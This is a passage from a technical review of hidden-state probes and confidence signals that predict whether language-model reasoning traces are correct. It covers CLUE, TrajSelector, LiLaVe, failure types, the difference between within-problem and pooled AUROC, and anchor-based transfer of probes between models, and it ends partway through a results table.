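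CLUE also classified single traces more accurately than GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, used as a judge. For Nemotron-1.5B on AIME 2024, CLUE classified 80.9% of traces correctly, compared with 58.6% for GPT-4o when it saw only the final response. CLUE's score is a large improvement over the 55% from calling every trace wrong. For Polaris-4B, CLUE scored 81.1%, but calling every trace correct would have scored 79.2%. On WebInstruct-verified, which covers subjects such as law and finance, CLUE scored 60.4% for Nemotron-1.5B. Always choosing the more common label would apparently have scored 68%, based on the study's counts of 1,263 and 2,737 solutions.

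*Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the paper, describes the separation more cautiously. Its abstract refers to "measurable geometric differences" between correct and incorrect solutions, whereas the earlier abstract called correctness geometrically separable.

### Does reinforcement learning make correctness easier to read?

Liang and colleagues also compared training methods on AIME 2024. When models ranked their own traces, CLUE helped the two models trained with reinforcement learning. For DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-4B, which were trained by imitation, it barely matched the majority vote or fell below it. The researchers argue that imitation uses only good solutions, while reinforcement learning also penalizes bad ones and so separates the two in the hidden states.

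The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. A single AIME problem changes a score by 3.3 points, and the models differ in more than their training. The results in the table also don't fit the pattern. CLUE improved on the majority vote for the distilled DeepSeek-8B on all three benchmarks, while its top-16 vote gained nothing for Polaris-4B on AIME 2024.

Two of the models that Zhang and colleagues probed have 32 billion parameters. One was distilled, and the other, QwQ-32B, was trained with reinforcement learning. On AIME, the probe for the distilled model classified 91% of the answers correctly, and the probe for QwQ-32B classified 82%. On MATH, the figures were 89% and 87%. The probes classified different sets of answers, so these results don't show that distillation is better, but they give no reason to think that a probe needs a model trained with reinforcement learning.

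### TrajSelector: a small language model as the probe

The probes described so far read each hidden state separately or compare two of them. *TrajSelector* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) feeds a whole sequence of hidden states to a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. The model that writes the traces, Qwen3-8B, stays unchanged.

TrajSelector splits a trace into steps at blank lines and takes the last hidden state at the end of each step. A small model takes these vectors as input instead of text and estimates the probabilities that each step is right, wrong or "buffer". A trace's score is the average probability of "right" across its steps, and TrajSelector picks the trace with the highest score.

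Only the final answers have labels, so every step in a correct trace counts as right and every step in an incorrect trace as wrong. The buffer makes this less harsh. For a step in a correct trace, the loss is

$$-\log(p_{\text{right}} + p_{\text{buffer}})$$

and for a step in an incorrect trace, $p_{\text{wrong}}$ replaces $p_{\text{right}}$. Suppose that a step in a correct trace gets probabilities of 0.5 for right, 0.4 for buffer and 0.1 for wrong. The loss is 0.11, compared with 0.69 without the buffer, so training doesn't push hard on steps whose quality is unclear. Giving every step a buffer probability of 1 would make the loss zero for all traces, so this formula alone doesn't force the scorer to separate good traces from bad ones. The results suggest that it did so anyway.

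Yu and colleagues trained TrajSelector on 133,700 traces from Qwen3-8B, half of them correct. They tested it on 260 problems from six mathematics competitions. The table gives the number of problems solved for different numbers of traces per problem. Among the reward models, EurusPRM has the best average at 32 traces.

| Method | 5 traces | 10 traces | 16 traces | 32 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
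| Majority vote | 111 | 108 | 122 | 124 |
| EurusPRM | 111 | 107 | 122 | 127 |
| TrajSelector | 121 | 124 | 130 | 137 |
| At least one correct trace | 131 | 148 | 161 | 168 |

With 32 traces, TrajSelector solved 13 more problems than the majority vote, an average gain of 4.6 percentage points across the competitions. It beat seven reward models by 4.3 to 12.1 points, although most of them have about 7 billion parameters.

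These gains over voting are among the largest for any internal signal, but the test setup may have helped. TrajSelector was trained on traces from the same model it scored, which gives it an advantage over general reward models. The main comparison also includes no scorer trained on the *text* of those traces, so it doesn't show how much the hidden states contributed.

The other feature is the limit of 10,000 tokens per trace. In the tests by Wang, Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B's average trace on AIME 2024 was longer than that, so the limit probably cut off many traces before they reached an answer. A scorer can gain a lot over random selection just by recognizing unfinished traces. This ability would explain less of the gain over majority voting, because unfinished traces usually have no answer to vote for.

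### LiLaVe: decision trees on 80 hidden states

LiLaVe, the classifier that Piotrowski and colleagues developed, is far cheaper. It takes hidden states from five layers at each of the last 16 tokens, scores all 80 with a set of decision trees and averages the scores. Its AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B were close to those of two reward models of the same size as Llama, each trained on more than 250,000 examples:

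| Benchmark | LiLaVe | Log-probability of the last tokens | Two reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.81 and 0.88 |
| MATH-500 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.79 and 0.90 |
| Linear equations | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.90 and 0.90 |

The scores depend on the sampling temperature. On GSM8K, a similar probe trained at a temperature of 1.1 had an AUROC of 0.79 on responses sampled at temperature 0 and 0.91 on those sampled at 1.1. More random sampling probably produces mistakes that are easier to spot. AUROCs from studies that used different temperatures are therefore hard to compare.

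A vote weighted by LiLaVe scores did best on all four benchmarks, with up to 16 responses per question. The gain over an unweighted vote was clearest on MATH and small on two sets of grade-school problems. Best-of-N selection, which picks the response with the highest score, became worse than an unweighted vote as the number of responses grew, as it also does with other graders.

LiLaVe's scores can also help decide when a second attempt is worthwhile. Asking Llama to correct every response lowered accuracy by 15 to 30 points, because Llama changed many right answers to wrong ones. Asking only when the score was low improved accuracy, substantially on two benchmarks and slightly on the others. The best threshold differed between benchmarks, so a user would need labeled examples to set it.

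### Which failures a probe catches

A probe trained on final answers gives the same label to every failed trace, but traces fail for different reasons. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, sorted failures by whether the model could still have recovered. They cut each incorrect trace at several points and let the model continue 8 or 16 times from each one. The share of continuations that end correctly is the rollout rate, $\hat p_t$. The best reachable value at step $t$ is the highest rollout rate from that step onwards:

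$$V^*_t = \max_{t' \ge t} \hat p_{t'}$$

It defines three types of failure:

- A capability gap is a trace with a best reachable value of 0.1 or less from the start, so the model hardly ever solves the problem from any point.
- In a near miss, the value stays above 0.1 to the end, so another attempt from the same point could still succeed.
- A PIT starts above 0.1 and falls to 0.1 or below partway through. The step where this happens is the PIT step.

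For example, rollout rates of 0.5, 0.125, 0.375, 0 and 0 give best reachable values of 0.5, 0.375, 0.375, 0 and 0. The trace is a PIT that becomes unrecoverable at the fourth point. The dip to 0.125 doesn't count because the rate then rises to 0.375.

Subhnil and colleagues collected 144,000 traces each from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with thinking on. About 17% of the 8B traces were incorrect. Of these, 53% were capability gaps, 38% were PITs and 9% were near misses.

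The researchers trained probes on similar hidden states with three kinds of supervision: the final label, the rollout rates, and the PIT step. The probe trained on final labels had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only 11 features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model checks its work, reached 0.78 for one model and 0.77 for the other. The difference is statistically significant but smaller than 0.05, the minimum the researchers had set in advance for crediting the hidden states with the improvement.

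The table shows how often this probe missed a failure, meaning that it gave an incorrect trace at least a 50% chance of being right:

| Failure type | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 72% | 80% |
| PIT | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

The probe is well calibrated overall, with errors of 0.014 and 0.024, but it misses about three quarters of the 8B model's failures. It can do both because most traces are correct, which makes the average prediction high. A stricter cutoff would catch more failures but also reject more correct traces. The difference between the types of failure would still matter, because the probe is most confident about the failures that continuing the trace can't fix.

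The ranking of PITs and near misses reversed when the training labels changed. On the 8B model, the probe trained on final labels scored a random PIT above a random near miss 76% of the time, compared with 40% for a probe trained on the rollout rates of incorrect traces. Both rankings can therefore be recovered from the same hidden states. However, the labels may not be the only cause of the reversal, because the first probe scores each step using only that step and earlier ones, while the second can also use later steps. The probes also weight steps differently and have different training schedules.

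### Finding the step where a trace fails

None of the single probes located the PIT step better than a rule that looks only at length. PIT steps usually come late, at a median of 70% of the way through a trace for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model. The length rule predicts the step

$$t = \mathrm{round}\big(f\,(L-1)\big)$$

for a trace with $L$ steps, where $f$ is a fraction fitted on other problems. With $f = 0.75$ and 20 steps, it always predicts step 14.

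The length rule came within two steps of the correct step on 46.9% of the 2,289 PITs from the 4B model. A probe trained directly on PIT steps scored 46.3% and did worse than the rule in all ten training runs. Averaging five such probes beat the rule by 2.6 points under one training setting and by 1.7 points under another, though the smaller lead could have been chance. For the 8B model, Subhnil and colleagues tested only a probe trained on rollout rates, which scored 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the length rule.

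This doesn't show that the information is missing from the hidden states. Because of an alignment error, the vector recorded for the last step came from an earlier step in about half of the traces. The labels are also noisy, because a few continuations give only a rough estimate of the chance of success. Each continuation was limited to 4,096 tokens, while the original traces could use 16,000, so some points may count as unrecoverable only because the model ran out of tokens.

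### The same model on new problems

A probe is more useful if it works on problems unlike those it learned from. Zhang and colleagues applied their probes for the distilled Llama-8B model to other datasets, with these AUROCs:

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

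A probe's ranking of answers mostly carries over from one mathematics set to another, but its probabilities become less reliable. On AIME, the calibration error was between 0.25 and 0.31 for probes trained on other datasets, compared with 0.10 for one trained on AIME. This is probably because AIME is harder. The reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that only about one in eight answers in the AIME test was right, far fewer than in the other training sets. A threshold of 0.85 chosen on MATH would therefore accept too many wrong answers on AIME.

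How well a probe carries over to other datasets also depends on the model. For the distilled Qwen-32B, every probe scored at least 0.72 on every other dataset. For QwQ-32B, the MATH probe scored 0.87 on AIME but only 0.55 on GSM8K, which is supposed to be easier.

In LiLaVe, by contrast, the classifier trained on GSM8K had an AUROC of 0.84 on MATH, almost as good as one trained on MATH, but the MATH classifier fell to 0.72 on GSM8K and 0.53 on linear equations. No simple rule, such as training on harder problems, seems to guarantee that a probe will generalize. Davidov and colleagues also report that their probes generalize across datasets, in experiments on GSM8K and OlympiadBench.

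CLUE's averages came entirely from mathematics, so its GPQA results test whether the method carries over to science questions. On GPQA, voting among the top 16 traces gained between 0 and 3 points, and the 1.5B model gained less than it did on AIME. The single top trace did worse than the majority vote for two of the three models.

### What the labels cost

Running a probe takes very little compute. LiLaVe scored 1,319 finished responses in 3.4 seconds on a laptop processor, once the hidden states were available, while a reward model took nearly 20 minutes on a data-center GPU. Both methods need the responses to be generated first, so Piotrowski and colleagues estimate that the total saving is at most a factor of two.

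Most of the cost lies in collecting labeled traces:

| Method | Labeled examples for training | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | About 4,000 to 9,000 answers per model and dataset | Each intermediate answer |
| LiLaVe | 5,000 responses per dataset | Final answer |
| CLUE | 20,000 traces per model | Final answer |
| TrajSelector | 133,700 traces | Final answer |

Software can check final answers with little compute, but the model has to generate the traces first. At 10,000 tokens each, CLUE's 20,000 traces would take 200 million tokens. The sample must also contain enough correct and incorrect traces. LiLaVe's AUROC was only 0.53 for Gemma 2 2B on MATH-500, probably because that model solved about 5% of the problems, which left too few correct examples.

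Rollout labels take much more compute. For an incorrect trace of 20 steps, the procedure that Subhnil and colleagues used starts with 8 continuations from each of 12 cutting points. That is 96 continuations and up to 390,000 tokens to label one trace.

Computing a formula takes no labels, although some formulas, such as the Latent-Trajectory signals, need a few to set a threshold. Whether labels are worth collecting depends on how well the formula already works. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500, log-probability had an AUROC of 0.67, while LiLaVe, which is trained on labeled traces, reached 0.88. For DeepSeek-8B on GPQA, CLUE used 20,000 labeled traces and got one more answer right than the DeepConf formula.

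## Does the signal read the attempt or the difficulty of the problem?

A probe can predict correctness by detecting that a particular trace has gone wrong, or by detecting that the problem is one the model usually gets wrong. Either can produce a high AUROC when traces from many problems are pooled, but only the first helps someone choose among several traces for the same problem. Most AUROCs in this field are pooled, including those for Latent-Trajectory signals and for probes at intermediate answers, so they don't show which of the two a signal detects.

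### Pairs from one problem and pairs from two

The correct and incorrect traces that AUROC compares can come from the same problem or from different ones. *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, which Bulut published in September 2026, splits the pooled figure accordingly:

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,A_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of pairs in which both traces come from the same problem.

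Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example with two questions and ten attempts at each. The model gets nine attempts right on the easy question and one on the hard question. A score gives 1 to every attempt at the easy question and 0 to every attempt at the hard one, so it contains no information about individual attempts. Ten correct and ten incorrect traces make 100 pairs:

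| Correct trace from | Incorrect trace from | Pairs | Counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | Easy question | 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| Hard question | Hard question | 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| Easy question | Hard question | 81 | 81 |
| Hard question | Easy question | 1 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.90. In the formula, $\lambda$ is 0.18 and the between-problem AUROC is 81/82, or 0.988. The within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5, as it is for any score that depends only on the problem, because all attempts at one problem tie.

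Pairs from the same problem make up a smaller share of all pairs as a benchmark grows. With 50 easy and 50 hard questions of this kind, they are 900 of 250,000 pairs, and ordering all 900 correctly would raise the pooled AUROC by less than 0.002. Studies commonly use one trace per problem, which leaves no same-problem pairs, so their pooled AUROC can't show by itself that a signal contains any information about the attempt.

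### Predicting the outcome after four tokens

The distinction matters most at the start of a trace, when the model has written almost nothing that could be right or wrong. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,500 MATH problems, half from the two easiest difficulty levels and half from the two hardest. Each model wrote one trace per problem, always choosing the most likely token. After four reasoning tokens, a logistic regression on last-layer hidden states predicted whether the answer would be right with an average AUROC of 0.84. Entropy and length together reached only 0.59 after eight tokens. David interprets the early hidden-state result as a self-assessment inside the model.

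The mix of problems could account for much of the result. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a score based only on which half a problem came from would have an AUROC of 0.77. The probe still had AUROCs of 0.77 within the easy half and 0.72 within the hard half, but problems also vary in difficulty within each half. David did not test a baseline that uses only the question. The limit of 512 tokens per trace is another way difficulty could affect the result. 566 traces were unfinished when they reached it, so for many hard problems the probe may only have had to predict that the model would run out of tokens.

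Bulut rebuilt the experiment using public data with 256 traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B for each of 128 MATH problems, so correct and incorrect traces can be compared within the same problem. The within-problem figures come from the 22 problems with enough traces of both kinds.

| Tokens written | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 |
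| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

After four tokens, the pooled AUROC is close to David's, but the probe is at chance within problems. The 95% interval for the within-problem result is 0.466 to 0.527, so a useful effect on average is unlikely. Weighting every pair equally gives 0.515, with an upper limit of 0.562.

Bulut's explanation is that after four tokens the hidden states still contain information about the prompt, including how hard the problem is, and that this information fades as the model writes. This fits the rebuilt probe well, since its AUROC had fallen to 0.56 by token 32, but it fits David's original probe less well, since that AUROC stayed around 0.8 for more than 100 tokens. The reconstruction therefore shows how a result like David's can arise, without establishing that David's arose that way.

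For a few problems, the signal does carry information about the attempt very early. When Bulut trained a separate probe for each of 22 problems, three of the probes had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens. For two of these three problems, the failed traces were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, so the probe had probably detected that the model was about to answer without reasoning. The three problems account for only 84 of the 2,178 failures and hardly affect the average.

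### What the question alone predicts

Within-problem evaluation needs many traces per problem. A researcher with only one trace per problem can instead measure how much a signal adds to a question-only baseline, which predicts whether the trace is correct from features available before the model writes anything.

Bulut ran such a test on two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, with the analysis fixed in advance. The baseline predictor used the problem's official difficulty level, its topic, five counts such as the number of characters and operators, and which model was answering. The full predictor added 15 internal signals from the first 512 tokens, including the average and trend of entropy and how far the hidden states moved between tokens. On held-out problems, the AUROC was 0.83 for the baseline and 0.85 with the signals. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.054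 to +0.167.

With only 33 traces from 17 problems, this test is too small to rule out a useful gain. For Gemma, the baseline already ranked all 16 traces perfectly, so the signals could not improve on it. For Ministral, the signals raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.76. Leaving the official difficulty level out of the baseline raised its AUROC from 0.83 to 0.91, which suggests that these figures depend heavily on chance.

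In a much larger analysis of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 traces, Bulut measured how well difficulty alone predicts correctness. For each trace, the proxy for difficulty was the share of the other attempts at the same problem that were correct. This proxy uses neither the text of the question nor the trace, and for 92% of the problems it relies on a single other attempt. Its pooled AUROC was 0.873, well within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that studies of hidden-state probes report. On 64 GPQA Diamond questions with 256 attempts each by Llama-3.3-70B, it was 0.917.

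Within a single problem, the proxy scores every incorrect attempt above every correct one. If nine of ten attempts are correct, each correct attempt has eight correct ones among the other nine, while the incorrect attempt has nine. The proxy also can't be used on a new problem, because it needs graded attempts. It shows that difficulty is enough to produce AUROCs of this size, but not that any given probe relies on difficulty. Each study has to test that for its own probe.

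Other comparisons with simple baselines have found small gains from hidden states. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by at most 3 percentage points over the best prompt-based baseline, which was within the noise. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to baselines that use the model's output raised the AUROC by 0.002 and 0.004 for two models on one task, and by 0.029 and 0.060 on a multiple-choice task. The labels in the first task depended on whether an identifier exists in a fixed knowledge base, and for a Qwen model the identifier alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.98.

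### How much whole traces reveal

Complete traces provide more information than early windows. Zhou and colleagues averaged token certainty over the full trace for five reasoning models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond. One of their certainty measures is the logit gap between the most likely token and the twentieth most likely. They also compared pairs of questions, calculating how often the model was more accurate on the question with the higher average certainty.

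| Model | Logit gap, within questions | Negative entropy, within questions | Logit gap, between questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.674 | 0.499 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.647 | 0.502 | 0.758 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.656 | 0.666 | 0.776 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.568 | 0.482 | 0.732 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.529 | 0.510 | 0.668 |

The logit gap separates right from wrong attempts moderately well for the Qwen3 models and the smaller Gemma, but barely for gpt-oss-20b. Entropy does no better than chance for both Qwen3 models, although Yu, Li and Wu found that Qwen2.5 models had higher entropy in failed attempts than in successful attempts at the same problems. Whether a within-question signal appears can therefore depend on which of the two confidence measures is used.

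With every pair weighted equally, the logit gap ordered 58.3% of same-question pairs correctly and 80.1% of pairs from different questions. About 99% of the pairs came from different questions, so the pooled AUROC, 0.799, was close to the different-question figure. A reader who saw only the pooled AUROC would greatly overestimate how well the logit gap can separate correct from incorrect attempts at the same question.

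Part of the between-question advantage comes from questions that a model always or never solves. Excluding these questions lowers the between-question average from 0.740 to 0.666. That is only 0.051 above the within-question average, and the interval for the difference includes zero.

Information about the question and information about the attempt also appear at different points in a trace. The first 1,000 tokens worked about as well as longer stretches for comparing questions, but short prefixes barely distinguished right from wrong attempts at the same question. The end of the trace distinguished them better, and scoring only the final answer's tokens gave an average within-question AUROC of 0.633.

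### A looped model with an early signal

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found an early signal that does hold when comparing attempts at the same question. A looped model runs the same layers several times for each token before predicting the next one. The 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro-RLTT runs its 48 layers four times, so a probe can use hidden states from four passes.

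Kirin gave the model synthetic logic questions, each with a few facts and rules and a statement to classify as true, false or unknown. The probe used the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of each response. Kirin excluded responses that had already stated an answer from the test. On a first set of 599 questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence.

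The gain shrank when Kirin controlled for difficulty on 1,164 new questions. The baseline now combined token confidence with six features of the question, such as the number of steps in the proof. It scored 0.681, and the hidden states alone scored 0.683. Combining the two raised the score to 0.734, but the interval for the improvement over the baseline, −0.006 to +0.109, just includes zero. One of the six features was which option is correct, which gave the baseline some unfair help.

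In pairs of one correct and one incorrect response to the same question, however, the probe scored the correct response higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. Across all 237 available pairs, scored by probes that had not seen the question in training, the correct response scored higher in 71%.

The probe seems to have detected haste. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the incorrect response went on to state its answer sooner than the correct one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly but only 52% of the others. This resembles the two problems in Bulut's data where failed traces were unusually short. The signal can also be found without hidden states. A simple classifier based on word frequencies in the prompt and the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the 73 held-out pairs correctly.

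Kirin could not establish the result elsewhere. The probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly on GSM8K and 57% of 102 pairs on a related checkpoint, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. The uncertainty intervals for both figures include 50%, the rate expected by chance. The evidence for an early within-question signal therefore comes from one model on one kind of logic puzzle.

More loops helped in a different task, ranking finished candidate answers by quality. Using hidden states from layer 8, a probe picked a best answer in 40% of the groups after the first loop, 56% after the second and 63% after the third, compared with 28% for random choice. Such a probe also worked on a standard transformer, so the information is available without looping.

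Ranking responses well did little to improve the model's answers. In one test, Kirin used 39 logic questions, each with four responses that included at least one right and one wrong. A probe on the full responses picked a correct one for 34 questions, compared with 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only surface features, such as length and whether the response was complete, picked a correct one for 35. Pushing the hidden states in directions derived from probes did not consistently improve the answers.

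### When the model writes its own candidates

A higher AUROC may not produce better answers, even when difficulty plays no part. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) scored multiple-choice options without any reasoning traces. For each of 50 training questions, they subtracted the average hidden state of the wrong options from the hidden state of the right one. They averaged these differences to get a direction, then scored each new option by taking the dot product of its hidden state with that direction.

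On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the direction had an AUROC of 0.693 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 0.578 for log-probability. Knowing how hard a question is would not help distinguish right options from wrong ones, because each question has one right option and nearly always three wrong ones. Choosing the highest-scoring option also raised accuracy from 41.0% to 61.1%.

The advantage disappeared when the candidates came from a model. The researchers generated five answers to each question in TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, and kept the one with the highest score. The chosen answer was right 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for ordinary greedy decoding. A perfect selector would have reached 46.7%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the format, since the direction came from short exam options and the new answers were sentences of varying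 length. Another likely reason is that a model's own mistakes are answers it rates as likely, so they are harder to tell from right answers than the wrong options in an exam.

Armstrong and colleagues found multiple-choice gains on ARC-Challenge in all five models they tested, but the baseline was weak because it scored each option without showing the model the others. Qwen2.5-7B scored only 48% with this baseline, compared with 80% with the direction. The gains also depended on the task. The direction from ARC-Challenge lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, by 11 to 27 points in three models. On TruthfulQA, a direction derived from 50 TruthfulQA questions raised accuracy by 38 to 52 points.

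### Choosing a trace and choosing a budget

Selecting one of several traces, filtering traces before a vote and weighting their votes all require information about the attempt. In the two-question example, choosing the highest-scoring of ten tied attempts means choosing at random, even though the pooled AUROC is 0.90. Confidence rewards also require this information when the training algorithm compares attempts at the same problem, as GRPO does.

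Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) showed in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* how misleading the usual measures can be for these purposes. They weighted votes by four kinds of confidence on nine models without long reasoning. The last column shows how many fewer responses a weighted vote of ten responses needed than a plain vote with the same accuracy.

| Confidence measure | Calibration error | Same-question pairs in the right order | Responses saved |
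|---|---|---|---|
| Model states 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Model states 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated measure saved the least, while ordering the four measures by how well they rank answers to the same question gives the same order as their savings. Four measures is a small sample, but the result makes sense, because confidence that depends only on the question can be perfectly calibrated and still have no effect on the vote.

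When deciding how many attempts to give a problem, though, a user does want to know its difficulty. Zhou and colleagues sampled traces for each question until 32 of them each had an average logit gap above a threshold over their first 1,000 tokens, or until they had 256 traces in total. Compared with always sampling 256, this used 82% fewer tokens and lowered majority-vote accuracy only from 78.7% to 78.4%. The majority vote usually settles well before 256 traces, so a smaller fixed number would also have saved many tokens.

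Weighting the votes by certainty over the last 500 tokens, which does require information about the attempt, raised average accuracy to 79.5%. The smaller Gemma gained 2.6 points, but the larger one gained nothing.

A failed trace can also help decide whether its problem is worth retrying. Subhnil and colleagues trained a classifier on a sparse re-encoding of the activations from one incorrect trace per problem. It separated problems that the model hardly ever solves from those where the trace was initially recoverable. Its AUROC exceeded that of the best baseline without internal signals by 0.055 for Qwen3-8B and 0.049 for Qwen3-4B.

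Pooled evaluation also suits abstention, where a user accepts some answers and rejects others across many questions. When Kirin accepted the 70% of answers that a probe scored highest, 92.6% were right, compared with 88.4% when the choice used only surface features. That probe used nearly the whole response. The probe on the first 48 tokens added nothing measurable to a baseline that included how well four finished responses agreed, so its only advantage was being available earlier.

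## Moving a probe from one model to another

Nearly all the probes described so far scored traces from the same model they were trained on. A probe that also worked on other models would save a lot of labeling, because a developer could train it once and keep using it when a new model comes out. But a probe's weights apply only to the hidden states of the model it was trained on.

### Why the weights don't carry over

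A probe's weights can't be reused on a model whose hidden states have a different width. The same layer number can also fall at a different relative depth, since layer 25 is near the end of a 32-layer model but only about halfway through a 48-layer one.

Even models with the same architecture and size use different directions for the same information. In principle, someone could rotate all of a model's hidden states and adjust its parameters to match. The model would write exactly the same text, but a probe trained before the rotation would no longer work. Training starts from random parameters, so nothing makes two models settle on the same directions.

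Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, swapped probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state. The probes predicted either which option a model would choose in a multiple-choice trivia question or which option was right. Probes used on the model they were trained on had an average AUROC of 0.966 across the six models in the study. Those swapped between Llama and Mistral averaged 0.480, no better than guessing.

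### Angles to shared examples

To get around this, Bakker and Louizos describe each trace by how similar it is to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. The mathematics version works as follows:

1. Every model processes the same 300 anchor problems.
2. For each anchor and each trace, the researchers join the hidden states from all layers into one long vector, $g$. For a trace, they first average each layer over the tokens written so far.
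3. They compute the angle between the trace's vector and each anchor's vector.
4. They train a logistic regression on one model's angles, freeze it and apply it to another model's angles.

For trace $x$ and anchor $a_i$, the angle is

$$R_i(x) = \arccos\left(\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_i)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a_i)\rVert}\right)$$

The length of the long vector depends on the model (131,072 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B), but the result is always a list of 300 angles. Using all layers together also avoids having to match the layers of one model to those of another.

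Here is an example with two anchors and two models of different widths:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0, 2) |
| Anchor 2 | (0, 1) | (0, −2, 0) |
| Trace | (3, 4) | (0, −8, 6) |
| Angle to anchor 1 | 53° | 53° |
| Angle to anchor 2 | 37° | 37° |

The angles are identical even though the vectors look unrelated, so a probe with one weight per angle gives both traces the same score. In real models, the angles match only roughly. The method works to the extent that independently trained models place the same examples close together.

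Scoring a new model's traces requires only their hidden states and one pass of that model over the anchors, without labels. It does not require retraining the probe or learning a converter.

Bakker and Louizos also measured how similarly different models arrange the anchors. In a safety task with 600 anchors, they hid which anchor in one model corresponded to which in the other, and gave a matching algorithm only the angles between anchors. It matched 20.7% of them correctly, compared with 0.16% for random matching. The transferred probe's average AUROC was 0.790 with the recovered matches, 0.832 with the true matches and 0.548 with random ones. Models from the same family were easier to match. On one dataset, the algorithm recovered 46.8% of the anchors within families and 5.3% across them.

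### What survives in mathematics

The mathematics test used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Each model wrote one solution per problem, always choosing the most likely token. After 128 tokens, a probe predicted whether the finished solution would be correct. Bakker and Louizos trained the probes on 2,000 MATH problems and tested them on MATH-500. The last column shows how many correct solutions the probe accepts when its cutoff lets through 10% of the incorrect ones.

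| Probe | AUROC | Correct solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe, same model | 0.779 | 40.7% |
| Anchored probe, same model | 0.818 | 49.1% |
| Anchored probe from another model, average | 0.752 | |
| Anchored probe from another model, calibrated | 0.780 | 38.7% |

Calibration here means choosing which model's probe to use. Each new model has three possible source models, and the researchers picked the one whose probe worked best on the other two. This requires labels from the source models but none from the new one. The calibrated probe scores 0.280 above chance, which is 88% of the original 0.318, compared with 79% without calibration. It ranks solutions about as well as an ordinary probe trained on the new model's own labels.

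This is a good result, but the probe may be detecting difficult problems rather than faulty solutions. There is only one solution per problem, so the AUROC doesn't compare correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem, and there is no comparison with a question-only baseline. The models probably find many of the same problems hard, which would help a difficulty detector to transfer. The same-model AUROC also hardly changes as the solution gets longer, from 0.813 after 64 tokens to 0.818 after 128 and 0.809 after 256. A probe that detected mistakes as the model made them should improve with more text.

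The test also doesn't cover long traces from thinking models. The four models write ordinary step-by-step solutions of at most 4,096 tokens, and 128 tokens would be less than 1% of a 20,000-token trace.

It also doesn't show that a cutoff transfers, because the cutoff in the table's last column was set with the new model's labels. Llama-3.1-8B solved 43.4% of the test problems and Qwen3-4B solved 85.1%, so a predicted chance of success that is accurate for one model could be far off for the other.

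### New families, and a failure on gpt-oss-20b

Bakker and Louizos then applied the probes to models outside the original groups. In each pair below, the first AUROC is for the transferred probe and the second is for an anchored probe trained on the new model. The safety task is to predict whether a separate classifier will label the model's reply to a Toxic-chat prompt as unsafe.

| Task | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-12B | gpt-oss-20b |
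|---|---|---|---|
| Right option in trivia questions | 0.902 / 0.926 | 0.936 / 0.955 | 0.944 / 0.959 |
| Unsafe reply | 0.876 / 0.896 | 0.726 / 0.869 | 0.669 / 0.731 |
| Correct mathematics solution | in the original group | in the original group | 0.524 / 0.787 |

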